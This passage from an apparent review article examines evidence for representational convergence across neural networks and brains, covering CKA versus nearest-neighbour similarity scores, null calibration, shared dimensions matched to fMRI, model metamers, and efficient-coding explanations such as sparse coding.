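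CKA is 1 if the kernels are identical apart from overall scale. If each network had only one unit, it would be the squared correlation between the two units. CKA is a global score because every pair of items counts, even pairs of unrelated items.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores most pairs. For each item *i*, let *N*_X(*i*) be the *k* items closest to it in the first network and *N*_Y(*i*) the *k* items closest to it in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

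mKNN = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_X(*i*) ∩ *N*_Y(*i*)| / *k*.

If *k* is 10 and a picture of a lighthouse has three of the same neighbours in both networks, it contributes 0.3. The distances to the neighbours make no difference.

### The original result

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language networks on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They calculated the neighbour score with *k* = 10 for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer, and kept the highest. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more it resembled the vision networks. The scores reached 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

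"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that could solve more of 19 test tasks were more like one another than the weaker networks were.

Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between networks of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similarly a network represents an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable, but the result would be more convincing if they had chosen the neighbour score before seeing the CKA results.

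### Why unrelated networks can look alike

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. One reason is their width, the number of units in a layer.

Suppose *X* and *Y* contain only independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and both networks have *d* units. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of *X*ᵀ*Y*, which has one entry for each pair of units, one from each network. Each entry is a sum of *n* random products, so its square is about *n* on average. There are *d*² entries, so the numerator is about *nd*².

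The denominator is roughly the same sum for *X*ᵀ*X*. This table also has *d* entries that pair a unit with itself. Each of these is about *n*, so together their squares add *n*²*d*. Therefore

CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*n*²*d* + *nd*²) = (*d*/*n*) / (1 + *d*/*n*).

The chance resemblance between any two units is tiny, but wide networks have so many pairs of units that it adds up. The neighbour score doesn't have this problem. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one network has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the other, however many units there are. For 1,024 items and *k* = 10, unrelated noise gives these scores:

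| Units | *d*/*n* | CKA | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

In the networks from the 2024 study, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8. But Shi and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, and the units in these networks are not independent. A thousand units that mostly rise and fall together behave like far fewer, so the chance level in real networks is usually lower than in the table.

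*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) proves that the formula for the neighbour score holds for any fixed sets of neighbours, and tests it by randomly re-pairing 5,000 images and texts. With *k* = 50, the predicted score was 0.010002 and the measured average was 0.010004.

Width also inflates CKA when two networks do share a signal. In an example from Gröger and colleagues, half of each unit's variance comes from a shared signal, and the true CKA is 0.25. But if the networks get wider while the number of items stays the same, the measured score approaches 1.

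Deeper networks can score as more alike by chance, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have about 1,000. If the pairs were independent and their chance scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 scores would typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 would be 3.2. The real effect is smaller because adjacent layers resemble each other.

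This hardly matters for the neighbour score. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, its chance level varies by only about 0.001 between pairs of layers, so even the best of 1,000 unrelated pairs would score about 0.013, far below 0.16.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high a score the same two networks get when the items no longer correspond. The procedure is called null calibration:

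1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, *s*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer. Recalculate all the scores and again keep the highest. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Calculate the calibrated score, max(0, (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)).

A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 falls only to 0.15, but a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 falls to 0.11.

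They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the 2024 study. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language network's ability to predict text:

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
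| Neighbour score, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score. The networks therefore have some global similarity, but there is little evidence that it grows with capability. Video and language networks showed the same pattern.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close items and is sensitive to their exact distances. After calibration, most pairs of networks were no more similar on this measure than chance would predict. The researchers concluded that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. This finding only partly weakens the 2024 paper, because Huh and colleagues had based their main result on neighbours.

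Shi and colleagues point out that calibration itself could have removed the trend in CKA. Suppose two networks reach their highest CKA, 0.5, in a pair of layers where shuffled items give 0.1. Another pair of layers, with a higher effective dimension, gives 0.45 even with shuffled items. This second pair raises the threshold to about 0.45, so the calibrated score is only 0.09, whereas the first pair's own threshold would give 0.44. The neighbour score avoids this problem because every pair of layers has the same chance level.

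The second row of the table gives this objection some support. The standard correction already removes most of the effect of width, yet the CKA score still rose with capability until Gröger and colleagues calibrated it. That rise could have come from searching more layers or from real similarity that the calibration removed. Neither the rise nor its disappearance after calibration is therefore good evidence for or against global convergence.

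### What happens with millions of items

A sample of 1,024 varied pictures contains few close matches. The nearest neighbour of a red car may be the only other car in the sample. Two networks could have the same nearest neighbour for that car and still organise cars in completely different ways.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. With 15 million pictures and captions, the score for one vision network and one language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for *k* = 1. In a collection this large, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision network may be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language network may be a caption about the same model of car.

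A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, so some agreement between the networks remains. But pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall wasn't an inevitable result of having more items.

When Koepke and colleagues set *k* to 1% of the collection, the score for vision and language stayed about the same at every collection size. In a collection of 15 million, this means comparing sets of 150,000 neighbours, which can show that both networks group cars together but not that the same cars are closest together in both. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration was agreement on broad categories.

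Similarly, with a million items and *k* = 10, better language networks no longer resembled the vision network more closely, but they did again when *k* was 1% of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including much newer ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the trend. A line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' similarity to the vision networks less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision networks were all versions of DINOv2, so these results don't show what would happen if vision networks improved at the same pace.

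Short captions account for some of the disagreement. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions raise the score. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words, and the vision and language networks still agreed much less than two vision networks do.

Vision networks resemble language networks less than they resemble each other, but the size of the gap depends on the score. On CKA, the similarity between vision and language networks was 83–92% of the similarity between vision networks. On representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two networks rank all the distances between items, it was only 51–58%. A few broad directions of variation dominate CKA, while RSA gives weight to the whole ranking.

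Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks agree on categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Results from the larger collections support this better than their RSA results do. Within single categories, the similarity between vision and language networks was 77–85% of the similarity between vision networks. When the researchers compared only category averages, it was about 84% of the similarity between the least similar pair of vision networks (0.79 against 0.94). By this measure, agreement within categories was hardly worse than agreement between them.

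### Links and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disagree with Gröger and colleagues for a different reason. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could therefore explain why the two scores give contrasting results. You, Jang and colleagues wanted a score that is global but ignores exact distances.

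The new score is based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, it generally rose with capability, much as the neighbour score did. The two scores ranked the 204 pairs of networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

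They then reduced the credit for a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length. If the lengths are *a* and *b* after putting both networks on a common scale, the link counts as

*w* = e^(−|ln *a* − ln *b*| / *τ*),

where a smaller *τ* (unrelated to the threshold in null calibration) makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of each calibrated score remained:

| *τ* | Credit if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
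|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test always lowers the score, so the fall alone means little. Judging by the figures, the lengths of shared links typically differed by roughly 10 to 15%, which many people would call fairly good agreement, although distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. More importantly, agreement rose less with capability as the test became stricter. More capable networks agreed on more links, but there was much less sign that they were approaching the same distances.

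You and colleagues conclude that the networks converge on which items are linked at both the local and the global scale. But the tree used for the global score also captures much local structure. It always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and one link can play this role for at most two items, so at least half of the tree's links join an item to its nearest neighbour. This helps explain why the two scores are so closely related. The remaining links connect separate groups, and a score based only on those would be a better test of global structure.

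This result seems to conflict with the finding that vision and language share only coarse structure. Koepke and colleagues found that shared links become rare as the collection of items grows, while You and colleagues found that they become more common as networks improve. Both can be true because You and colleagues used the original 1,024 items, among which even the nearest neighbours are often quite different from each other. They haven't shown that the trees would still agree in a collection of a million items. Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that the links between very similar items probably wouldn't match, though the links between broad groups might.

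### Untrained networks can be more alike

Shuffling the items shows what score two networks would get if their responses were unrelated, but not how much of their similarity comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this by comparing trained language models with untrained ones, whose weights were still random. They used 14 models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions.

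The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. These models generally have more units per layer than there were problems, so chance inflates both figures. But the neighbour score also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435, and it is much less vulnerable to this inflation, since its chance level with *k* = 5 is only about 0.006.

Usama and Chang attribute the models' high initial similarity to their shared architecture. A random network still passes on much of the information in its input, so two problems with similar wording tend to produce similar activity in any network of this type. Training then makes the models less alike, as each learns to emphasise different things.

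This result is a problem for anyone who treats a high score between two language models as a sign that both have learned the same model of the world. It is less of a problem for comparisons between vision and language, since a picture's pixels have little obvious similarity to the letters of its caption. The result also doesn't show that bigger models are less alike than smaller ones, because the comparison was between trained and untrained models, not between models of different sizes.

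Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models process their input similarly but produce their answers differently. The size of the gap probably depends on how one divides the layers, because in another comparison they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

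The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This is the opposite of what we would expect if similarity came from representing reality correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. This explanation fits the idea that demanding tasks have fewer solutions, but Usama and Chang proposed it after seeing the result.

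Even the information that models share may have little effect on what they do. A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activity that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another.

### Learning how a scene changes

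Most of these studies use still pictures and text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that predict what happens next in simulations of, for example, a maze, a block that an agent pushes or a piece of rope. Each system had a fixed vision network and a predictor that learned from its output. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks differed.

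After one round of training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks they were built on. By the tenth round, many had become more alike again, but they had not generally become more similar to their own vision networks. Learning to predict the same events therefore seems to have produced some of the agreement. The researchers measured similarity with the neighbour score, comparing every predictor with one that had performed especially well.

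The exception was the predictor built on ResNet, whose score stayed low throughout. ResNet is a convolutional network, while the other vision networks were all transformers. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to this difference in architecture, but the ResNet system also performed much worse, succeeding 26% of the time in one task compared with 68% to 90% for the others. The Platonic view also predicts that a weak network will be different, so this experiment can't show whether architecture or poor performance explains the low score.

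### What converges, and on which data

The best-supported claim is that more capable vision and language networks increasingly place the same items close together when the items are as varied as a thousand pictures from Wikipedia. The networks match on broad similarity but not on exact distances. Among millions of items, where the nearest neighbours are much more alike, the networks have few nearest neighbours in common, and better language models don't clearly increase the overlap.

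Networks that receive the same kind of input agree in much finer detail. But some of the agreement between language models exists before training, so a high similarity score alone doesn't show that they have converged. The evidence would be stronger if trained models were more similar to each other than untrained networks with the same design are, and if their similarity kept rising with size.

These results also come mostly from networks trained on human data, so their agreement on broad categories could partly reflect how people divide up the world. The simulations don't use captions, but their vision networks had already learned from photographs taken by people.

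## Do the dimensions that networks share match brains and human concepts?

Researchers split each network's representation into dimensions and check which of them reappear in other networks, in brain recordings and in people's judgements. This shows what the networks share and whether brains share it too, which a single similarity score for two networks doesn't. The dimensions that many vision networks share match brains better than the rest do, and people find them easier to interpret. But these results come from photographs, and networks that respond similarly to photographs can respond completely differently to images optimised for one of them.

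### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Most large comparisons use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. It divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a huge number of neurons. Four of the research groups below used the same recordings, so their results are not fully independent. The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs.

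One way to compare a network with a brain is to fit a mapping model that predicts each voxel's response from the network's activity. A good prediction may depend on only a small part of the network. If a voxel's response follows five of a network's 1,000 dimensions, the mapping model can predict it from those five alone, even if the other 995 have no counterpart in the brain.

The other way is to compare tables of similarities, using CKA or RSA. This requires no mapping model, but a few dimensions that vary a lot across images can dominate the score. Suppose two representations each have 1,000 independent dimensions, and the variance of the *k*th is proportional to 1/*k*. They share the first ten dimensions and nothing else. CKA counts each dimension in proportion to the square of its variance, so

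CKA = (1 + 1/2² + … + 1/10²) / (1 + 1/2² + … + 1/1000²) ≈ 1.55/1.64 ≈ 0.94.

The score is close to 1 even though the two representations share only 1% of their dimensions, which carry 39% of the variance.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) found that activity in the human visual cortex has a long tail of weaker dimensions. Its variance fell steadily across nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. When the researchers rotated one person's responses to line up with another's, the two people shared many of these dimensions, far more than when the researchers shuffled the images. RSA and CKA would miss most of this agreement.

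### Scoring one dimension at a time

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, gave each dimension its own scores. They used principal components: the first is the direction in which a layer's activity varies most across images, the second is the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For 872 photographs that all eight people had seen, they did the following:

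1. They recorded each layer's activity, ignoring where in the image each feature appeared, and split it into components.
2. They predicted each component from the activity of every other network in the same set. The component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values on photographs left out of the fitting.
3. They predicted the same component from each person's fMRI responses. Its brain similarity is the average correlation across the eight people.

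They predicted the network from the brain, so a dimension that the brain lacks gets its own low score instead of being hidden by a few dimensions that match well.

Most components scored close to zero on both measures. A small number scored high on both, and hardly any matched the brain without also being common among networks. The table shows the correlation between the two scores in four sets of networks. The last column corrects for each component's rank by variance, because components with high variance tend to be easier to predict from anything.

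| How the networks differed | Networks | Components | Correlation | Corrected for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correlation is strongest for untrained networks, so it can't by itself show that learning leads networks and brains to the same dimensions. Even random filters preserve broad differences in brightness, which brains also register.

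The scores themselves are better evidence. The most universal components of trained networks matched the brain much more closely than those of untrained networks did, and their content was more meaningful. In the second-to-last layer, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs of people, food, animals and sports. Their similarity table correlated at 0.37 with one based on written captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal components and 0.05 for the most universal components of untrained networks.

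Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal components, and its RSA score with the visual cortex stayed about the same or rose slightly. They conclude that universal dimensions account for most of the similarity that such scores detect. This is reasonable, but universal components also tend to have high variance, and a few high-variance dimensions can dominate such a score whether or not they are universal. The result doesn't show that the brain lacks the less universal dimensions.

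Chance matches are less of a problem here than in the comparisons between whole networks, because unrelated activity should give a correlation of about zero on photographs left out of the fitting, however many units a network has. The networks within each set had learned from the same images, which is a more serious limitation. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained separately on objects, scenes, faces and places. These networks still shared some dimensions, and the shared dimensions again matched the brain best.

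### Which shared dimensions make sense to people?

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied what the shared dimensions contain. They showed 162 vision models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and calculated a similarity table *S* for each model's second-to-last layer. They then looked for a table *W* with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

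*S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ.

Each column is a dimension and gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. Two photographs are similar to the extent that they have high weights on the same dimensions. One dimension might have high weights for photographs of food, and another for photographs of red things.

This gave 162 × 50 = 8,100 dimensions. The researchers paired each dimension of one model with one dimension of another, measured how well the weights agreed, and averaged the scores over the other 161 models. They corrected the scores by shuffling the photographs, so that 0 means chance agreement. The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model scored only about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of the practical maximum. Untrained networks and raw pixels scored close to zero.

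Online participants then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions. For each one, they looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights and decided whether these shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. They saw a shared concept in 80% of the most universal dimensions, with or without a shared appearance.

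#### What universality depended on

A model's average universality was almost unrelated to its size (correlation of 0.08) or its accuracy at classifying images (−0.04). This fits poorly with the Platonic view, which predicts that more capable networks have more in common. But the method used only 50 dimensions per model, so it might miss finer agreement that does grow with capability.

Architecture made no reliable difference among 64 models trained on the same task, nor did a larger training set in a comparison of 12 models. The evidence on training objectives is less clear. In one comparison, models trained by contrastive learning scored much higher than other self-supervised models, but with only ten models the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction.

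Among models with the same architecture and training images, the training task clearly affected universality. Models trained to classify objects had the most universal dimensions, and those trained to remove noise from images had the least universal ones. All the task groups scored well below the typical model. In a separate test, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, which seems right, though narrow training does appear to reduce it.

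The universal dimensions were also no more important to each model's own similarity table. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time, the loss of accuracy in reconstructing the table had a correlation of 0.01 with that dimension's universality. Chen and Bonner, by contrast, found that universal components tend to have high variance. The methods probably explain the difference. Principal component analysis produces many components, most with very little variance, while Mahner and colleagues summarised each model with just 50 dimensions. The result from Mahner and colleagues means that a large part of how a typical model organises objects is unique to that model.

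#### The match with monkeys and people

Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74). They also better predicted which of three objects a person would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Both halves predicted poorly, but the more universal half beat chance by more than twice as much. Eight of nine models became more universal after other researchers trained them further to match human similarity judgements.

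This is some of the best evidence that networks share human concepts and not just edges and textures. But it depends on photographs of everyday objects that people have names for. The set has 12 pictures of each kind of object, which makes it easy to find dimensions that sort images by category, and it can't show how networks would organise images that mean little to people. The ranking of models stayed similar with more cluttered photographs, but these also showed everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the models were also mostly built for tasks that people find useful. The shared dimensions could therefore reflect the structure of the world, or people's choices about what to photograph, name and build.

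### Do better models look more like brains?

If brains and networks approach the same representation, more capable models should match brains better. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with 594 vision models and 36 language models. They used CKA to compare the models with fMRI responses from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The vision models received the photographs the participants had seen, and the language models received captions of them.

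Better models matched the brain more closely, with a correlation between performance and brain alignment of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Shen and colleagues suggest that language forces learners towards brain-like solutions more strongly than vision does. However, the people in the scanner were looking at pictures, not reading, so the 2026 conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* attributes the language result to agreement between a caption's meaning and the brain's response to the picture.

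Chance could also contribute to the trend, because more capable language models are usually wider, which inflates CKA. Using thousands of images limits this effect, but Shen and colleagues' p-values test whether alignment is related to performance, not whether it exceeds what the same model would score with shuffled images. They also found that models' alignment scores were almost perfectly correlated between people (at least 0.997 for language models), and took this as a sign of universal principles. It could equally mean that the scores depend mainly on some general property of the model, such as its width.

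Shen and colleagues reported that brain alignment rose faster than performance during training. In language models, alignment levelled off after about 10% of training, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half of their final values. In vision models, alignment reached 85% of its maximum after 20% of training, while accuracy improved more gradually. Shen and colleagues suggested that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they can reach higher performance.

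The conference version adds Granger tests, which check whether a quantity can be predicted better from its own history and another quantity's history than from its own history alone. Past alignment predicted future performance more reliably than past performance predicted future alignment. But the new version calls alignment only an "early-emerging correlate" of learning, which describes the evidence better. Networks may learn broad distinctions first, such as indoors versus outdoors, and these dominate CKA. Alignment would then rise early even if later abilities didn't depend on it. To show that they do depend on it, researchers would have to suppress the brain-like dimensions during training and see whether performance suffered.

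### Shared geometry between people

The match between networks and brains is easier to judge with a benchmark, such as how well one person's brain matches another's. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) measured the match between people without telling their algorithm which responses belonged together. They trained an encoder for each of eight people, using different photographs for each person, to turn fMRI responses into a list of numbers that stayed stable when the person saw the same photograph again.

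The algorithm then divided each person's responses into clusters and matched the clusters between each pair of people using only the clusters' similarities to one another. It used these matches to calculate a rotation that lined up the two people's responses, then refined the rotation step by step. The researchers combined the rotations to put all eight people's responses in one coordinate system.

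They tested the result on 515 new photographs that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, they ranked all 515 of another person's responses by their similarity to it. The correct one had an average rank of 2.1, compared with 258 by chance, and came first 82% of the time. Shuffling the identities of the photographs confirmed that this was far above chance. Because a rotation was enough to align them, people's responses must have a similar overall geometry. Swapping cow with ship and tractor with gull left the small kernel unchanged, but this is evidently not a serious problem with thousands of photographs.

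Artificial networks matched people less well. Here the researchers did use matching pairs of network and brain responses to fit the mapping. When the mapping had to preserve geometry as far as possible, the best of four networks had an average rank of 13.3. With ordinary regression, which can stretch some dimensions and shrink others, the best average rank was 5.9. The networks therefore contain much of the information in the brain's responses but arrange it differently.

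The comparison favours people somewhat, because every person's data went through the same type of encoder. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues note that this may have contributed to the shared geometry. People also have very similar brains and lives, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence of a universal representation than agreement between a person and a network would be.

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained on brain recordings rather than comparing the brains directly. The recordings were electroencephalograms (EEGs), which measure electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers gave 14 models from five families EEGs from six people watching the television series *The Big Bang Theory*.

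They estimated the chance level by shifting one recording in time relative to the other, which keeps each recording smooth but breaks the match between them. Brain activity changes gradually, so any two models will tend to treat neighbouring moments as similar. Ordinary shuffling destroys this pattern and makes the chance level too low. All 78 pairs of models from different families exceeded the time-shifted baseline on the neighbour score, and 75 did on CKA. In one comparison between EEG and vision models, the raw score rose with the size of the EEG model, but so did the baseline.

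Within each family, models that better preserved standard EEG measures, such as the strength of different brain rhythms, more closely resembled models from other families. Model size did not consistently predict this resemblance. The result is partly expected, because two models that preserve the same measures will represent the same moments as similar on those measures. Better EEG models also resembled language models more on CKA, but not consistently on the neighbour score, and the results for vision models were mixed. These findings are preliminary because they come from only 14 models and six people.

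### Images that one network recognises and people don't

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but have the same effect on an observer. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for networks. They recorded a layer's activity for a natural image, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image produced nearly the same activity. If the network ignores the same differences that people ignore, people should still recognise the object in the new image.

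Participants recognised metamers from the early layers of ten standard vision networks, but their accuracy fell to near chance (about 6%, with 16 categories to choose from) for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks themselves still classified the metamers correctly. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks that recognise spoken words.

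Poor matching doesn't explain this. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network put it in the same class as the original stimulus and the network's activity matched much more closely for the two than for random pairs of natural stimuli.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too. The metamers that were easier for people to recognise were also easier for other networks. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, rather than a general difference between artificial networks and people.

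Networks can share dimensions even though they fail to recognise one another's metamers. Suppose a dimension for dogs takes the value *a*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *u*(*x*) in one network and *b*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *v*(*x*) in another. The shared part *s* responds to dogs, while *u* and *v* are close to zero for every photograph, so *a* and *b* agree almost perfectly across photographs. But an algorithm that starts from noise can raise *a* by increasing *u* alone. The first network then responds as it would to a dog, while the second does not. Chen and Bonner, and Mahner and colleagues, scored their dimensions on photographs, where *u* and *v* would have almost no effect.

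Brain comparisons based on natural images can miss the same problem. People couldn't recognise the late-layer metamers of five networks, including those ranked first, second and fourth on a standard benchmark for predicting activity in the visual cortex. Across 26 vision networks, those with better scores on this benchmark did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

Adding a brain-like structure did not solve the problem either. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally resistant to adversarial attacks. One had built-in Gabor filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The other blurred its signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. People recognised the blurring network's metamers much more easily, though mainly when the metamers came from intermediate layers.

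Training networks on adversarial examples also made their metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, though still harder than natural images. These improvements suggest that better training or design could remove more of the disagreement. The networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiments can't show how much disagreement remains in more capable systems.

People might have blind spots that other people don't share. Researchers can't test this in the same way, because they can't measure and control a person's neural activity precisely enough to create such metamers. Feather and colleagues think large individual blind spots are not inevitable in a system that recognises objects, since fairly simple changes reduced them in networks.

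## Physical constraints or environment statistics as the cause of convergence

Networks, monkeys and people could share dimensions because they learn from the same world, in which objects have edges and dogs usually have fur. They could also share them because they face similar constraints: spikes use energy, connections take up space, the number of cells is limited, and firing rates can't be negative. The natural abstraction and Platonic views explain convergence mainly by the shared world, while the convergent abstraction view uses both explanations.

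Efficient-coding models, such as the one for the smell circuit, combine physical constraints with environment statistics. Dorrell and Whittington explain that most of these models have one part that measures how good a code is and another that limits the resources it can use. In the fly's eye, for example, a cell with a limited range of responses wastes any it reserves for contrasts that rarely occur. It does best when it uses every response equally often, so its response should change fastest around the most common contrasts. Simon Laughlin showed in 1981 that cells in the fly's visual system come close to this. The best code therefore depends on both the cell's limited range and how often each contrast occurs in the fly's surroundings.

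### Edge detectors from natural images

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for the set of patterns that best describes natural images when only a few patterns can be active at once. This is called sparse coding. It treats a small image patch *I* as a sum of patterns *φ*ᵢ with strengths *a*ᵢ, and in one common version it minimises

‖*I* − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ‖² + *λ* Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity. The algorithm finds the best strengths for each patch, then slightly adjusts the patterns to lower the total. After many patches of natural scenes, the patterns resembled the Gabor filters of simple cells, at various positions, angles and sizes.

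A row of four pixels shows why the images matter. An edge might have the values (1, 1, −1, −1). Describing it pixel by pixel takes four strengths of size 1, so the penalty is 4*λ*. A set that includes the pattern ½(1, 1, −1, −1) needs only one strength of 2, which halves the penalty. For a single bright dot, (2, 0, 0, 0), the pixel-by-pixel description needs one strength of 2, for a penalty of 2*λ*, while the edge pattern and the three similar patterns that complete its set each need a strength of 1, for a penalty of 4*λ*. Which set has the lower penalty therefore depends on whether the images consist of edges or dots. If the images were pure Gaussian noise, neither set would have an advantage, because such noise has the same statistics in every set of perpendicular patterns.

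Natural images alone don't explain why learners develop edge detectors, because the penalty is also necessary. If *λ* were zero, both sets would reconstruct every patch perfectly, and there would be no reason to prefer either.

Shan and Cottrell (2013), in *Efficient Visual Coding*, extended this approach to several stages of vision. They combined sparse coding with a sparse form of principal component analysis and, from patches of natural images, obtained receptive fields like those of cells in the retina, V1 and the next visual area, V2. But Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, point out that nobody knows the exact conditions under which sparse coding produces Gabor filters. It's therefore hard to say how different the images would have to be before the edge detectors disappeared.

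### A narrower retina with the same images

The retina and the visual cortex process the same scenes, but cells at the retina's output respond to spots, while many cells in V1 respond to edges. Scene statistics alone can't explain this difference.

Lindsey and colleagues trained networks to sort small greyscale photographs into ten classes. The first two layers represented the retina, and up to four more convolutional layers represented the visual areas of the brain. The researchers kept the images and the task the same and varied the number of channels at the retina's output. A channel is a set of units that apply the same filter at every position in the image. With 32 channels, most units at the retina's output were edge detectors. With four, two or one, these units had centre-surround receptive fields, and edge detectors appeared in the next layer, which again had 32 channels.

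The edge detectors drew mainly on centre-surround units lined up along the edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the cortex. When the researchers added a second narrow layer to imitate the relay in the thalamus, it developed centre-surround fields too. To test whether the limit on the number of filters caused these fields, they let each unit at the retina's output learn its own filter. The fields were still centre-surround, so they depended on the number of cells rather than the number of filters. The units also fell into two groups like the retina's ON and OFF cells, which prefer a light or a dark centre.

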